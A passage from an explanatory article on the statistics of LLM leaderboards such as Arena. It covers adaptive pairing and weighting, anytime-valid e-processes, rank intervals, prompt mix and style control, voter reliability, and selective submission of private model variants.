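*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* sets out the conditions under which this weighting works. The organisers must know the selection probabilities used at each draw. Every pair's probability must stay at or above a fixed minimum, and the probabilities must stabilise over time. The choice of pair can't depend on advance knowledge of the vote, and the mix of prompts must remain stable.

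A schedule that stops playing settled pairs, as sorting and the Game Arena scheduler do, breaks the second condition, and no weighting can recover votes that had no chance of being cast. The paper also proves that if a pair's chance of selection shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can have an error that keeps shrinking at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. Adding a judge model doesn't remove this limit as long as human votes are noisy.

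Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends heavily on a few votes on rarely drawn pairs. In the example, the weighted estimate of A's lead over C has a standard error of about 24 points. An even split of the same 2,100 battles would reduce that error to about 11 points. The uneven schedule would need almost five times as many battles to match that precision.

Organisers can limit this loss by scheduling some battles uniformly across pairs. If they reserve half the battles for this, the variance of the weighted estimate is at most twice as large as under a fully uniform schedule, and if they reserve a tenth, it is at most ten times as large. On Arena's text board, reserving half the votes would provide about 51 battles per pair.

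These figures weaken the case for adaptive schedules if the aim is an accurate overall score. With the weights, an adaptive schedule estimates the same score as a uniform schedule, but often less precisely. It keeps its advantage for direct questions about the pairs it plays most. In a related setting, where a single model is tested on a set of questions, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that choosing questions uniformly sometimes beat more adaptive rules on synthetic data.

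A judge model can recover some of the lost precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes PP-Rank, which first fills in the judge's predicted votes on a large set of prompts, then uses the weighted human votes to estimate and remove the judge's errors. If the judge is good, the human and predicted votes differ little, so large weights reduce precision less. If the judge is useless for some pair, the method ends up ignoring its predictions for that pair. In synthetic experiments, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision.

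### What a sandwich error covers

Ordinary standard errors assume that the Bradley-Terry formula is right and that each vote counts once. Weighted votes break the second assumption. In the example above, software that treats an A–C vote with a weight of 21 (one over its selection probability) as 21 separate votes would report a standard error of about 6 points, a quarter of the correct figure.

The sandwich estimate calculates the variance as

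J⁻¹ V J⁻¹.

The outer part, J, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. The middle part, V, measures how far the votes fell from the predicted win rates, using the square of each weight. If the formula holds and all weights equal one, V and J are the same in large samples, and the result reduces to the ordinary variance.

Chiang and colleagues chose this method over the bootstrap, which refits the scores to resampled votes, because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they were designed to. But they drew the true scores from a Bradley-Terry model and ran only 20 trials per setting, so the test provides little evidence about how the intervals perform when that model is wrong.

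When the formula is wrong, a sandwich interval covers the best-fitting score under the chosen weights, so it can't correct for a poor choice of weights. In the cycle with only A–B and B–C battles, it would be a valid interval around 141 points, which gives the wrong answer about whether A beats C.

### Reading the leaderboard every day

The 5% error rate of a 95% interval applies to one planned check, but a leaderboard updates continually. Suppose two models are equal, the same number of votes arrives each day, and the interval for their gap is checked daily. The chance that the interval has excluded zero at least once is about 8% after two days, 19% after ten and 32% after 50. If the checking never stopped, a false lead would almost certainly appear eventually.

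This matters most when somebody acts on the first clear result. A developer might announce that its model ranks first as soon as the intervals separate, when chance has often made the gap look larger than it is.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times, each time at a nominal 5% error rate. A false order appeared at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. With a single planned check, the same tests were wrong in less than 4% of runs. Real models are rarely exactly equal, and when the simulated models differed by 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, the error rate fell to between 5% and 12%.

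### Leaderboards that stay valid at every look

Anytime-valid leaderboards keep the chance of any false claim below 5% over the whole life of the comparison. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SERPANT, a method for battles that runs an e-process for each ordered pair of models and uses a tournament-like rule to choose the next battles. Its guarantee holds under adaptive pairing without any weights, because choosing a pair in response to earlier results doesn't improve the odds of the e-process's next bet.

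According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the 5% error equally among all ordered pairs. With ten models there are 90 pairs, so an account has to reach 1,800 instead of 20. The table shows roughly how many votes an e-process would need with the ideal stake.

| Claims covered by the 5% error | Threshold | Votes if A wins 60% | Votes if A leads by 10 Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction for one pair | 20 | 150 | 7,200 |
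| All pairs among 10 models | 1,800 | 370 | 18,100 |
| All pairs among 427 models | 3.6 million | 750 | 36,500 |

Most of this increase comes from the number of claims rather than the freedom to look at any time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate, a conventional test with a fixed number of votes would need about 155 votes for one pair, and about 420 with the correction for ten models. Nobody knows the ideal stake in advance, so in practice an e-process will need more votes than the table shows.

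SERPANT's e-processes certify direct results, so they don't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. But Gu and colleagues also extend these results by transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, the method adds that A beats C. In the cycle above, this step would produce a false claim however much data the platform collected, so a platform that suspects cycles should publish only the direct results.

Two other methods apply to benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions. Khosravi and Huo start with every possible ordering of the models, including ties (13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight). Each ordering implies that certain claims, such as "B is better than A", are false. The method discards an ordering when the e-processes for those claims reach an average of 20, and it reports only what holds in every remaining ordering. For larger pools, it uses shortcuts to avoid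 listing every ordering.

In the simulation with six equal models and 200 checks, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs. On real scores from 395 language models, with a single planned check halfway through each benchmark, it confirmed at least as many pairwise orders as the strongest conventional method on five of six benchmarks, and four percentage points fewer on the sixth. At an earlier planned check, the conventional methods confirmed more. Kuang and Xia's own method needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than this one, their baseline, to find the top five among 15 models.

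*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with models whose answers vary from run to run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking of ten models from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in nine cases out of 20. The paper's method repeats the whole benchmark and groups related answers, such as the turns of one conversation, into blocks. It makes the size of each bet proportional to the block's share of the benchmark. If it bet more on blocks that favour one model, it could certify a lead for that model when the two models' averages were equal. After two runs of GSM8K, the method had confirmed the order of 41 of the 45 pairs.

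If one visitor to a battle site casts many votes, those votes may reflect the same tastes and prompts, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Game Arena's program exaggerated its evidence in a similar way when it counted each team battle as four results.

| Method | Data | Allows adaptive pairing | Allows repeated looks | What it ranks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Bradley-Terry fit with sandwich errors | Battles | Yes, if every pair keeps a minimum chance | No | Best-fitting strengths, with all pairs weighted equally |
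| Gu and colleagues | Battles | Yes | Yes | Direct results between pairs |
| Khosravi and Huo | Shared questions | No | Yes | Average score |
| Gao and colleagues | Repeated runs of a fixed benchmark | No | Yes | Average score |

None of these methods gives a battle site an equal-weight Bradley-Terry ranking that stays valid when people check it every day. Organisers could get close by giving every pair a minimum chance of being compared, applying the weights, announcing results only on dates fixed in advance, and correcting for the number of announcements.

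### Intervals for ranks and ties for first

A model's rank depends on its gaps to all the other models, so the margin on its own score can't give an interval for its rank by itself. Suppose two models' scores are 15 points apart and have independent errors, each with a standard error of 5 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, since each extends almost 10 points either way. But the 95% margin on the gap is about 14 points, so the data can distinguish the two models.

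A better method puts a confidence interval around the gap between each pair of models. If three models in a pool of 30 are clearly above model A and 20 are clearly below it, A ranks between 4th and 10th. For this range to be reliable, every interval must contain the true gap. Ten models have 45 gaps, so if each interval has a 5% chance of missing, about two will miss on average. If the ten models are equally well measured, 95% confidence that all 45 intervals are correct requires a multiplier of about 3.16 instead of the usual 1.96. Keeping the intervals as narrow as before would take about 2.6 times as many battles.

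PP-Rank calculates this multiplier from the estimated errors and their correlations. Its guarantee applies at one time chosen in advance. Chiang and colleagues also use a simultaneous interval to assign ranks, but they guarantee only that, with high probability, no model is ranked below its true position. Some models may be ranked above theirs.

Rank intervals can be very wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports that in October 2026, the leader of Arena's mathematics board had a rank interval from 1st to 29th, and the top five models had intervals covering 27 ranks on average. "Tied for first" describes such a result better than ranking the models from one to five. It means that any of them could be the best given the votes, not that they are equally good.

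More votes will eventually break many of these ties, but the resulting order may depend on the schedule. If two models are 2 points apart and a different mix of opponents could move the gap by 15, even a statistically certain lead could reverse under another schedule. Gao and colleagues' method lets organisers set a minimum margin and certify only larger leads. A battle site could set its margin to the error it expects from the Bradley-Terry formula and report smaller gaps as ties.

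### A side-by-side test

A live platform could measure how much adaptive schedules distort its rankings by running a uniform and an adaptive schedule at the same time. Simulations based on the Bradley-Terry formula and replays of stored votes can't settle this question. After a visitor enters a prompt, the site would pick one of the two schedules at random and use it to draw the two models. Both streams would then get the same mix of prompts and voters, and the site would record the selection probability for every battle. If the two streams were similarly precise, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point shift in one gap among ten leading models would require about 1,700 battles per pair in each stream. Across all pairs and both streams, that comes to roughly 150,000 battles, or 1.6% of the votes on Arena's text board.

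If the unweighted adaptive scores matched the uniform ones, organisers could drop the weights and still run fewer battles. If the scores matched only after weighting, any claimed reduction in battles would have to account for the variance that weighting adds. If the weighted scores still differed by more than chance would explain, then probably either the recorded probabilities were wrong or some pairs had no chance of meeting. The site could also log every claim that one model is better than another on the day it first appears, then check those claims against a large set of later uniform battles. The share that proved false would show how far people who check the ranking daily can trust the published intervals.

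## Which prompts should decide the ranking?

A side-by-side test of two schedules keeps the prompts the same. If the prompts change instead, the order of the models can change even when every pair meets equally often and every vote is honest. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of all other prompts. If coding makes up a share c of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

0.60c + 0.45(1 − c) = 0.45 + 0.15c,

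which passes 50% when c passes one third.

| Coding share | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | −35 points |
| 20% | 48.0% | −14 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 70 |

More votes would make any of these rows more precise, but they can't show which row is right. A target ranking therefore needs a stated prompt distribution, meaning which prompts the models are compared on and in what proportions.

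Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar effect on a leaderboard built into the company's own chat app. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering won more often on difficult prompts than versions that don't, but those prompts were too rare to raise the reasoning versions in the ranking. Only 12.4% of the prompts were about coding. With that share, B would lead in the example above, winning 53.1% of battles.

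Early data from Chatbot Arena showed how much win rates can vary by topic. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming in Python, 73% on SQL database queries and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts per topic, the margins of error are up to 18 percentage points, but the gap between game programming and film recommendations is too large to be chance. GPT-4 led on every topic, so a different mix of these topics would have changed the size of its lead but not the order of the two models.

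### Taking prompts as users send them

The simplest policy is to accept whatever people type. Chiang and colleagues chose it for Chatbot Arena because it gives visitors a reason to come and produces prompts from real use. Nobody selects prompts that suit a particular model, and new ones keep arriving, so developers can't just train on a published list. The prompts were also varied, and automatic grouping produced 600 topics, the largest with only 1% of the prompts.

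But visitors to a free comparison site may not represent everyone who uses AI. Chiang and colleagues warned that prompts from a chat page might differ from those that models receive inside companies' products or in specialised fields. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, similarly warns that the prompts, the users and their decision to take part all influence the arena's ranking, and therefore asks readers to treat the positions as indicative.

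The site's design also affects the mix of prompts. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in which visitors chat directly with a model into battles between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes began to count in May. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Both sources are real use, so preferring real prompts doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

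An open site also lets a group of users shift the mix of prompts. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) started with a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of battles in that language. This lifted some models by as many as 15 places. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian battles.

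The experiment probably overstates how much new prompts in those languages would change the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues accepted languages with as few as 20 battles, less than one per model on average, so some of the apparent strengths were probably luck, and the copying amplified them. However, models also rose by up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language.

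### Fixing a mix and reweighting the votes

Organisers can instead state the mix they want and weight the votes to match it. Each vote's weight is its category's target share divided by its actual share. Suppose A and B have played 2,000 battles, 20% of them on coding, and the organisers want coding to count for half. Each coding vote gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each other vote gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This raises A's win rate from 48% to 52.5%, which puts A ahead of B.

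Supporters of this approach like that readers can see the mix and disagree with it. A company that knows 70% of its staff's prompts are about coding can apply that share to the same votes. But reweighting makes the result less precise, because half of it depends on only 400 battles. The standard error of A's win rate is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if the organisers had collected 1,000 battles of each kind. To reach 1.1 with the original mix, they would need about 3,100 battles.

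Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving every group equal weight, much as Game Arena does with its games. Adding many Hungarian prompts would then have little effect on the ranking. But Hungarian would also have as much influence as English, and a language with 20 battles would contribute mostly noise. Giving each group a stated share of the total weight, or capping its weight, would avoid both problems.

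The organisers also have to decide whether to average win rates or scores across prompts. Suppose A wins 99% of battles on 15% of prompts and 40% on the rest. A's average win rate is 48.9%, so it loses slightly more often than it wins. But a 99% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 798 Elo points and a 40% win rate to a deficit of 70, so averaging the scores puts A 60 points ahead. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the win rates and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. This reproduces the ranking that votes on the chosen mix of prompts would give, which is usually what a reader wants.

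### Separate rankings by category

Others would publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt instead of choosing one mix. In November 2025, Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields, such as "law and government" and "medicine and healthcare", and an Expert ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of its prompts. A hospital can then use the medical ranking without guessing how much medical prompts contribute to the overall score.

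Categories need clear boundaries. In October 2025, Arena found that its Coding category included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown formatting. It changed the rule to exclude them and applied the change to old votes as well.

Narrow categories also need a lot of data. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL queries needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, but SQL makes up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting that many would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. The Expert ranking has the same problem with new models. Arena's leader in mid-November 2026 had 4,273 votes. If 5.5% of those were on expert prompts, it would have about 235 expert votes and a margin of error of around 44 points instead of 10.

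More rankings also give each model more chances to come first by luck. If ten equally good models appear in eight independent rankings, each model has a 57% chance of leading at least one of them. A developer that advertises only its best category can therefore claim a lead that is due to chance. Organisers can guard against this by correcting for the number of categories, as they would when checking one leaderboard repeatedly.

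### A ranking for each prompt

Frick and colleagues take the idea further and predict a separate ranking for every prompt. They replace the part of a small language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley-Terry strength for each competitor, then train it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. The trained model can rank competitors on a new SQL question by using what it learned from votes on similar questions.

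They tested the method on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The per-prompt rankings predicted these votes better than a single average ranking did. The improvement was several times as large as the average ranking's improvement over a coin flip.

They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best on it, and entered it in Arena as a single model. In January 2025, the best of four versions scored 1389, 25 points above the strongest individual model it could choose. That lead corresponds to a win rate of 53.6%. Picking the best of four versions exaggerates the gain somewhat, and the researchers say that version's unusually high score could be due to chance. However, all four versions beat the strongest individual model.

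A predicted ranking can be wrong for a kind of prompt that is rare in the training data. New models also can't be ranked until they have received votes and the predictor has been retrained. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a model for a task than to deciding first place on a public leaderboard.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) use a simpler formula to measure the uncertainty of each rank. A model's strength is a baseline plus an adjustment for each tag on the prompt, such as "code" or "creativity". They calculate an interval for each model's rank from the gaps in strength between models.

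They applied this to ten models and about 140,000 Arena votes. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative prompts, and each 95% interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked 2nd on complex coding prompts (95% interval 1st to 3rd) and 9th on creative prompts (4th to 10th). No single mix of prompts could produce both rankings.

Many of the other differences were uncertain. On prompts tagged only as problem solving, eight of the ten models had rank intervals that ran from 1st to 8th or lower. The results also depend on assuming that the adjustments for different tags can be added together. Grok-4 ranked 5th on prompts tagged only as code, and its last place on complex coding comes from adding the adjustments for six tags.

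Prompt length produced a similar pattern in an older set of five models. A version of GPT-4 was clearly first on prompts shorter than 240 tokens (pieces of words), but above 1,127 tokens, each model's rank interval covered all five places. The average prompt in Arena's early data had only 95 tokens, so there was little evidence about long ones, and the wide intervals don't mean the models were equally good at them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest choosing by cost or speed when the ranking can't separate the models.

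### Giving every pair the same prompts

Organisers should use the same mix of prompts for every pair of models, whatever mix they choose. Suppose A and an exact copy of A both play B, but half of A's battles are on coding and only a fifth of the copy's are. If A wins 52.5% of its battles and the copy wins 48%, A's fitted rating will be 31 points higher than that of an identical model.

With a fixed list of prompts, organisers can prevent this by stratifying the schedule, or giving each pair the same number of battles in every category. The main benefit is fairness rather than precision. When coding makes up one third of the prompts, stratifying reduces the variance of A's win rate by only 2% compared with drawing prompts at random. On a live site, where prompts aren't known in advance, organisers can draw both models at random after the prompt arrives, which gives every pair the same mix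 of prompts on average.

Scale AI's arrangement is riskier because its users are already chatting with a model of their choice, and that model is always one of the two in the battle. If programmers tend to choose a particular model, that model will face more coding prompts than the others. Scale AI's formula corrects for any advantage a model gets from already being in the conversation, but not for differences in prompts.

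Arena draws both models at random when it turns a direct chat into a battle. It still found that models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation had an advantage, as did the model shown on the left. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

Repeated prompts can also distort the mix. In July 2025, Arena began counting how often each exact prompt appeared and capping the number of votes it kept for the most common 0.5%. This removed about 10% of all votes. The method takes little compute, but a prompt counts as new if a single word changes. Catching near-duplicates requires grouping prompts by meaning, which risks merging questions that differ in an important detail. Somebody who wants the ranking to reflect actual use could also object that a question asked by thousands of people should count thousands of times. A cap is easier to defend when a few visitors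 send the same prompt repeatedly than when many people send it independently.

Repetition also affects the margins of error. Suppose 20 people judge the same two answers to each of 100 prompts. This gives 2,000 votes, but if one answer contains an obvious mistake, most of the 20 will vote against it. If m votes share a prompt and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the win rate is larger than for independent votes by a factor of

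1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 2,000 votes are worth about 690 independent ones. A bootstrap that resamples individual votes would not account for this. Organisers should resample prompts, keeping each prompt's votes together, or resample users if a few people cast many votes each. On Scale AI's platform, users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total, so resampling by user should matter less there than on a site with a small group of regulars.

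### Holding length and formatting constant

The mix of prompts isn't the only thing that affects votes. On Scale AI's platform, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Style control adds such differences to the Bradley-Terry formula so that the models' scores no longer include their average effect. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the formula for length is in effect

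P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B) + γz)), with z = (L(A) − L(B)) / (L(A) + L(B)).

L is the length of each answer, and the fit estimates γ together with the strengths. Because of the division, a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). The researchers add similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

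Suppose γ is 0.5 and A's answers are always twice as long as B's. Length then adds 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 to the log-odds, or about 29 Elo points. If A leads by 40 points in the ordinary ranking, it leads by 11 with style control.

When Li and colleagues applied the method in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Arena later added controls for emojis and tone, and found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

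The result depends on which features the organisers include. This table gives the ranks of five models on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025:

| Model | No controls | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
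| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Loading time shows why these corrections are controversial. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought. But models that think for longer may also give better answers, in which case correcting for loading time would underrate those models.

The same objection applies to length and formatting. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often more useful, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality and that their analysis can't separate the two. The effect of style also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena found that it was different for answers based on web searches and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula for that ranking. Using a judge model doesn't solve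 the problem either, since *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that these models' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

It would help to run a randomised test in which the same model gives a short and a long answer to each prompt and people vote between them. This would measure the effect of asking for more length, though the longer answer might still contain better content. Until there is more evidence of this kind, it makes sense to publish both rankings. A company that sets the length and format of answers itself may prefer the controlled ranking, while somebody who uses a chatbot with its default settings should look at the ordinary one.

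### When prompts and users change

An unchanged model can also gain or lose points when the prompts change. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" brought so many new visitors to Arena that requests for pictures began to appear in rankings of models that couldn't produce them. Arena filtered these requests out. In May 2026, it added direct-chat votes, which shifted the mix more permanently towards coding and harder prompts.

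If the coding share rises from 20% to 50%, and the copy of A from the earlier example was tested before the change and A after it, the ranking would again put two identical models 31 points apart. The change would affect a model's score only if the model beats its rivals more often on some kinds of prompt than on others.

*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes a trade-off in how to treat old votes when the mix of prompts may change. A score that updates after every battle, like Elo, adapts to the new mix but never settles. A score fitted to all the votes together settles if the mix is constant, but doesn't adapt when the mix changes. For models with fixed weights, organisers can avoid both problems by reweighting old votes to match the current mix, provided they have recorded the category of every prompt and the old votes cover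 all the categories.

Anchor models, a few models with fixed weights that are compared in every period, help detect changes in the mix of prompts. Suppose two anchors have the same strengths as A and B. If the first one's win rate against the second rises from 48% to 52.5%, the prompts or the voters must have changed, because the models are fixed. If users' tastes within each category stayed the same, the rise means that the coding share went from 20% to 50%. Detecting a shift of this size with 80% probability takes about 1,900 battles between the two anchors in each period. Scale AI also calls Llama 4 Maverick an "anchor", but setting its score at 1,000 points only fixes the scale and doesn't correct for changes in prompts.

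Anchors connect the periods, but they can't show how a retired model would have done on the new prompts. To find out, organisers have to keep the old model running for some weeks after its successor arrives, so that both answer the same prompts and are judged by the same voters. Arena did something similar in 2023 when it brought back the March release of GPT-4. With hosted models, the developer has to agree to this before switching off the old version.

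### Who votes, and how well they judge

A ranking also depends on who compares the answers. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's early voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Scale AI's verified users in 2025 were international, but much younger and better educated than the general public. Scale AI reports that about 32% were in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe and 9% in Africa. Their median age was 31, and only 7% were 55 or older. Almost 89% had a college degree, and 57% had an advanced or professional one. English accounted for 65% of the prompts.

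Educated voters can still miss mistakes. To check the quality of the votes on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge a sample of battles, each of which compared GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

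Overall agreement between voters and experts ranged from 73% to 83%, which Chiang and colleagues describe as high. But two people who both usually prefer GPT-4-Turbo will often agree even if they never choose it for the same reasons. If one picks it in 81% of battles and the other in 89%, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on about 75% of battles. The last column of this table gives this chance agreement, calculated from the published win rates assuming no ties.

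| Weaker model | Who is compared | Agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

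When GPT-4-Turbo was compared with Llama 2 13B, the voters agreed with the first expert no more often than this baseline. The raw percentages therefore overstate how strongly the study supports the reliability of individual votes. The study supports the ranking better, because voters and experts all put GPT-4-Turbo first, though the voters gave it a smaller lead. They preferred it to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, or by about 254 Elo points, while the first expert preferred it 89% of the time, or by about 370 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Current models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, so these figures may not apply to today's leaderboards.

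Voters may also disagree because they want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 early Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average rank correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

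Much of this disagreement could be noise. Each user sent 59 different prompts on average, and the dataset has 20 models. With one battle per prompt, each user's ranking rests on about six battles per model, which gives a standard error of more than 140 Elo points. Even people with identical tastes would get very different rankings from so few votes. The two averages also differ greatly despite coming from the same votes, which suggests a problem with the estimates. A Bradley-Terry fit can give extreme scores to models that have won or lost all their battles, and such records are common with only six battles each.

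Shuffling the votes among users would show how much correlation to expect if everybody had the same tastes. If the real correlations were clearly lower, the users would differ in what they ask or in what they like. To tell which, researchers would need several people to judge the same answers to the same prompts. Reweighting the prompts can handle differences in what people ask, but differences in taste call for separate rankings for different groups of voters.

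## Who may enter models, and which scores are published?

A ranking can mislead if developers choose which of their scores the public sees, even with a good schedule, a stated mix of prompts and careful voters. Arena lets developers test private variants, which are model versions that run under an anonymous label before release. The developer sees their scores before the public does. Entering several versions and publishing only the best score is called selective submission. It can raise a developer's score because the chosen version was lucky or because it really is better.

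### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model with about 1,000 votes each, so that every score has a standard error of 11 Elo points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten averages 1.54 standard errors, so the top-scoring version will on average look about 17 points better than it is.

| Equal versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
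|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The usual margin of error does not account for this, because it is calculated as if there were only one entry. With one version, the whole 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying above the true score. That chance rises to 22% for the best of ten versions and to about half for the best of 27.

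Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard where each developer enters only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this inflation in *SOTA or Luck?* for benchmarks where all models attempt the same tasks. They draw a smaller random set of tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. They repeat this thousands of times, scale the average excess to the full number of tasks, and subtract it from the leader's full-benchmark score.

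On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered that score by 0.9 percentage points. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. However, it accounts only for entries on the leaderboard, not for private variants.

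### Luck and real differences

A developer's versions are rarely equal. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 11, the scores will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points. The best of ten will then score about 35 points above the developer's average version. On average, the real share of that lead is

20² / (20² + 11²) = 77%,

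or 27 points, and the other 8 points are luck.

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Best score above the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 17 points | 0 | 17 |
| 11 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 40 | 64 | 59 | 4 |

If the developer releases the winner and Arena collects new votes for it, those votes will reflect only the real part of its score. The published score drops to that level at once only if Arena discards the private test votes. If Arena keeps them, the excess shrinks gradually. For example, if ten equally strong versions had 1,000 votes each, adding 2,000 new votes to the winner's total reduces the excess from 17 points to about 6. Getting it below 2 points takes about 7,500 new votes.

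Fresh votes can't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions, and it isn't obvious that they should, since a developer that uses voters to find its best version releases a better model. But "better" here means better at winning votes on Arena, perhaps because of the length or tone of its answers, and a rival that can test only one version doesn't get the same help.

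### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, documented how developers used private testing on Arena. The research team assembled about two million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers, along with leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025. Part of the data came from Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena had apparently removed private variants from the data it released, so the team also ran a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The program asked the models who they were, and usually who had trained them. These questions should not have affected the scores, because Arena discards battles that contain them.

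The answers linked 64 private models to ten organisations, and another 14 remained unidentified. Meta had 27 on the text board before it released its Llama 4 models, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had 16 more on the board for models that read images. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. The evidence is also weak for seven of Meta's 27 variants, which the team identified from one to four replies each, compared with at least eight for each of the other 20. The exact count is therefore uncertain, and the program may have missed some variants, but Meta clearly tested many.

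### How much the variants could have gained

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows the scores of those 27 variants, so the team estimated the possible gain by simulation. It reports that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points, but elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions.

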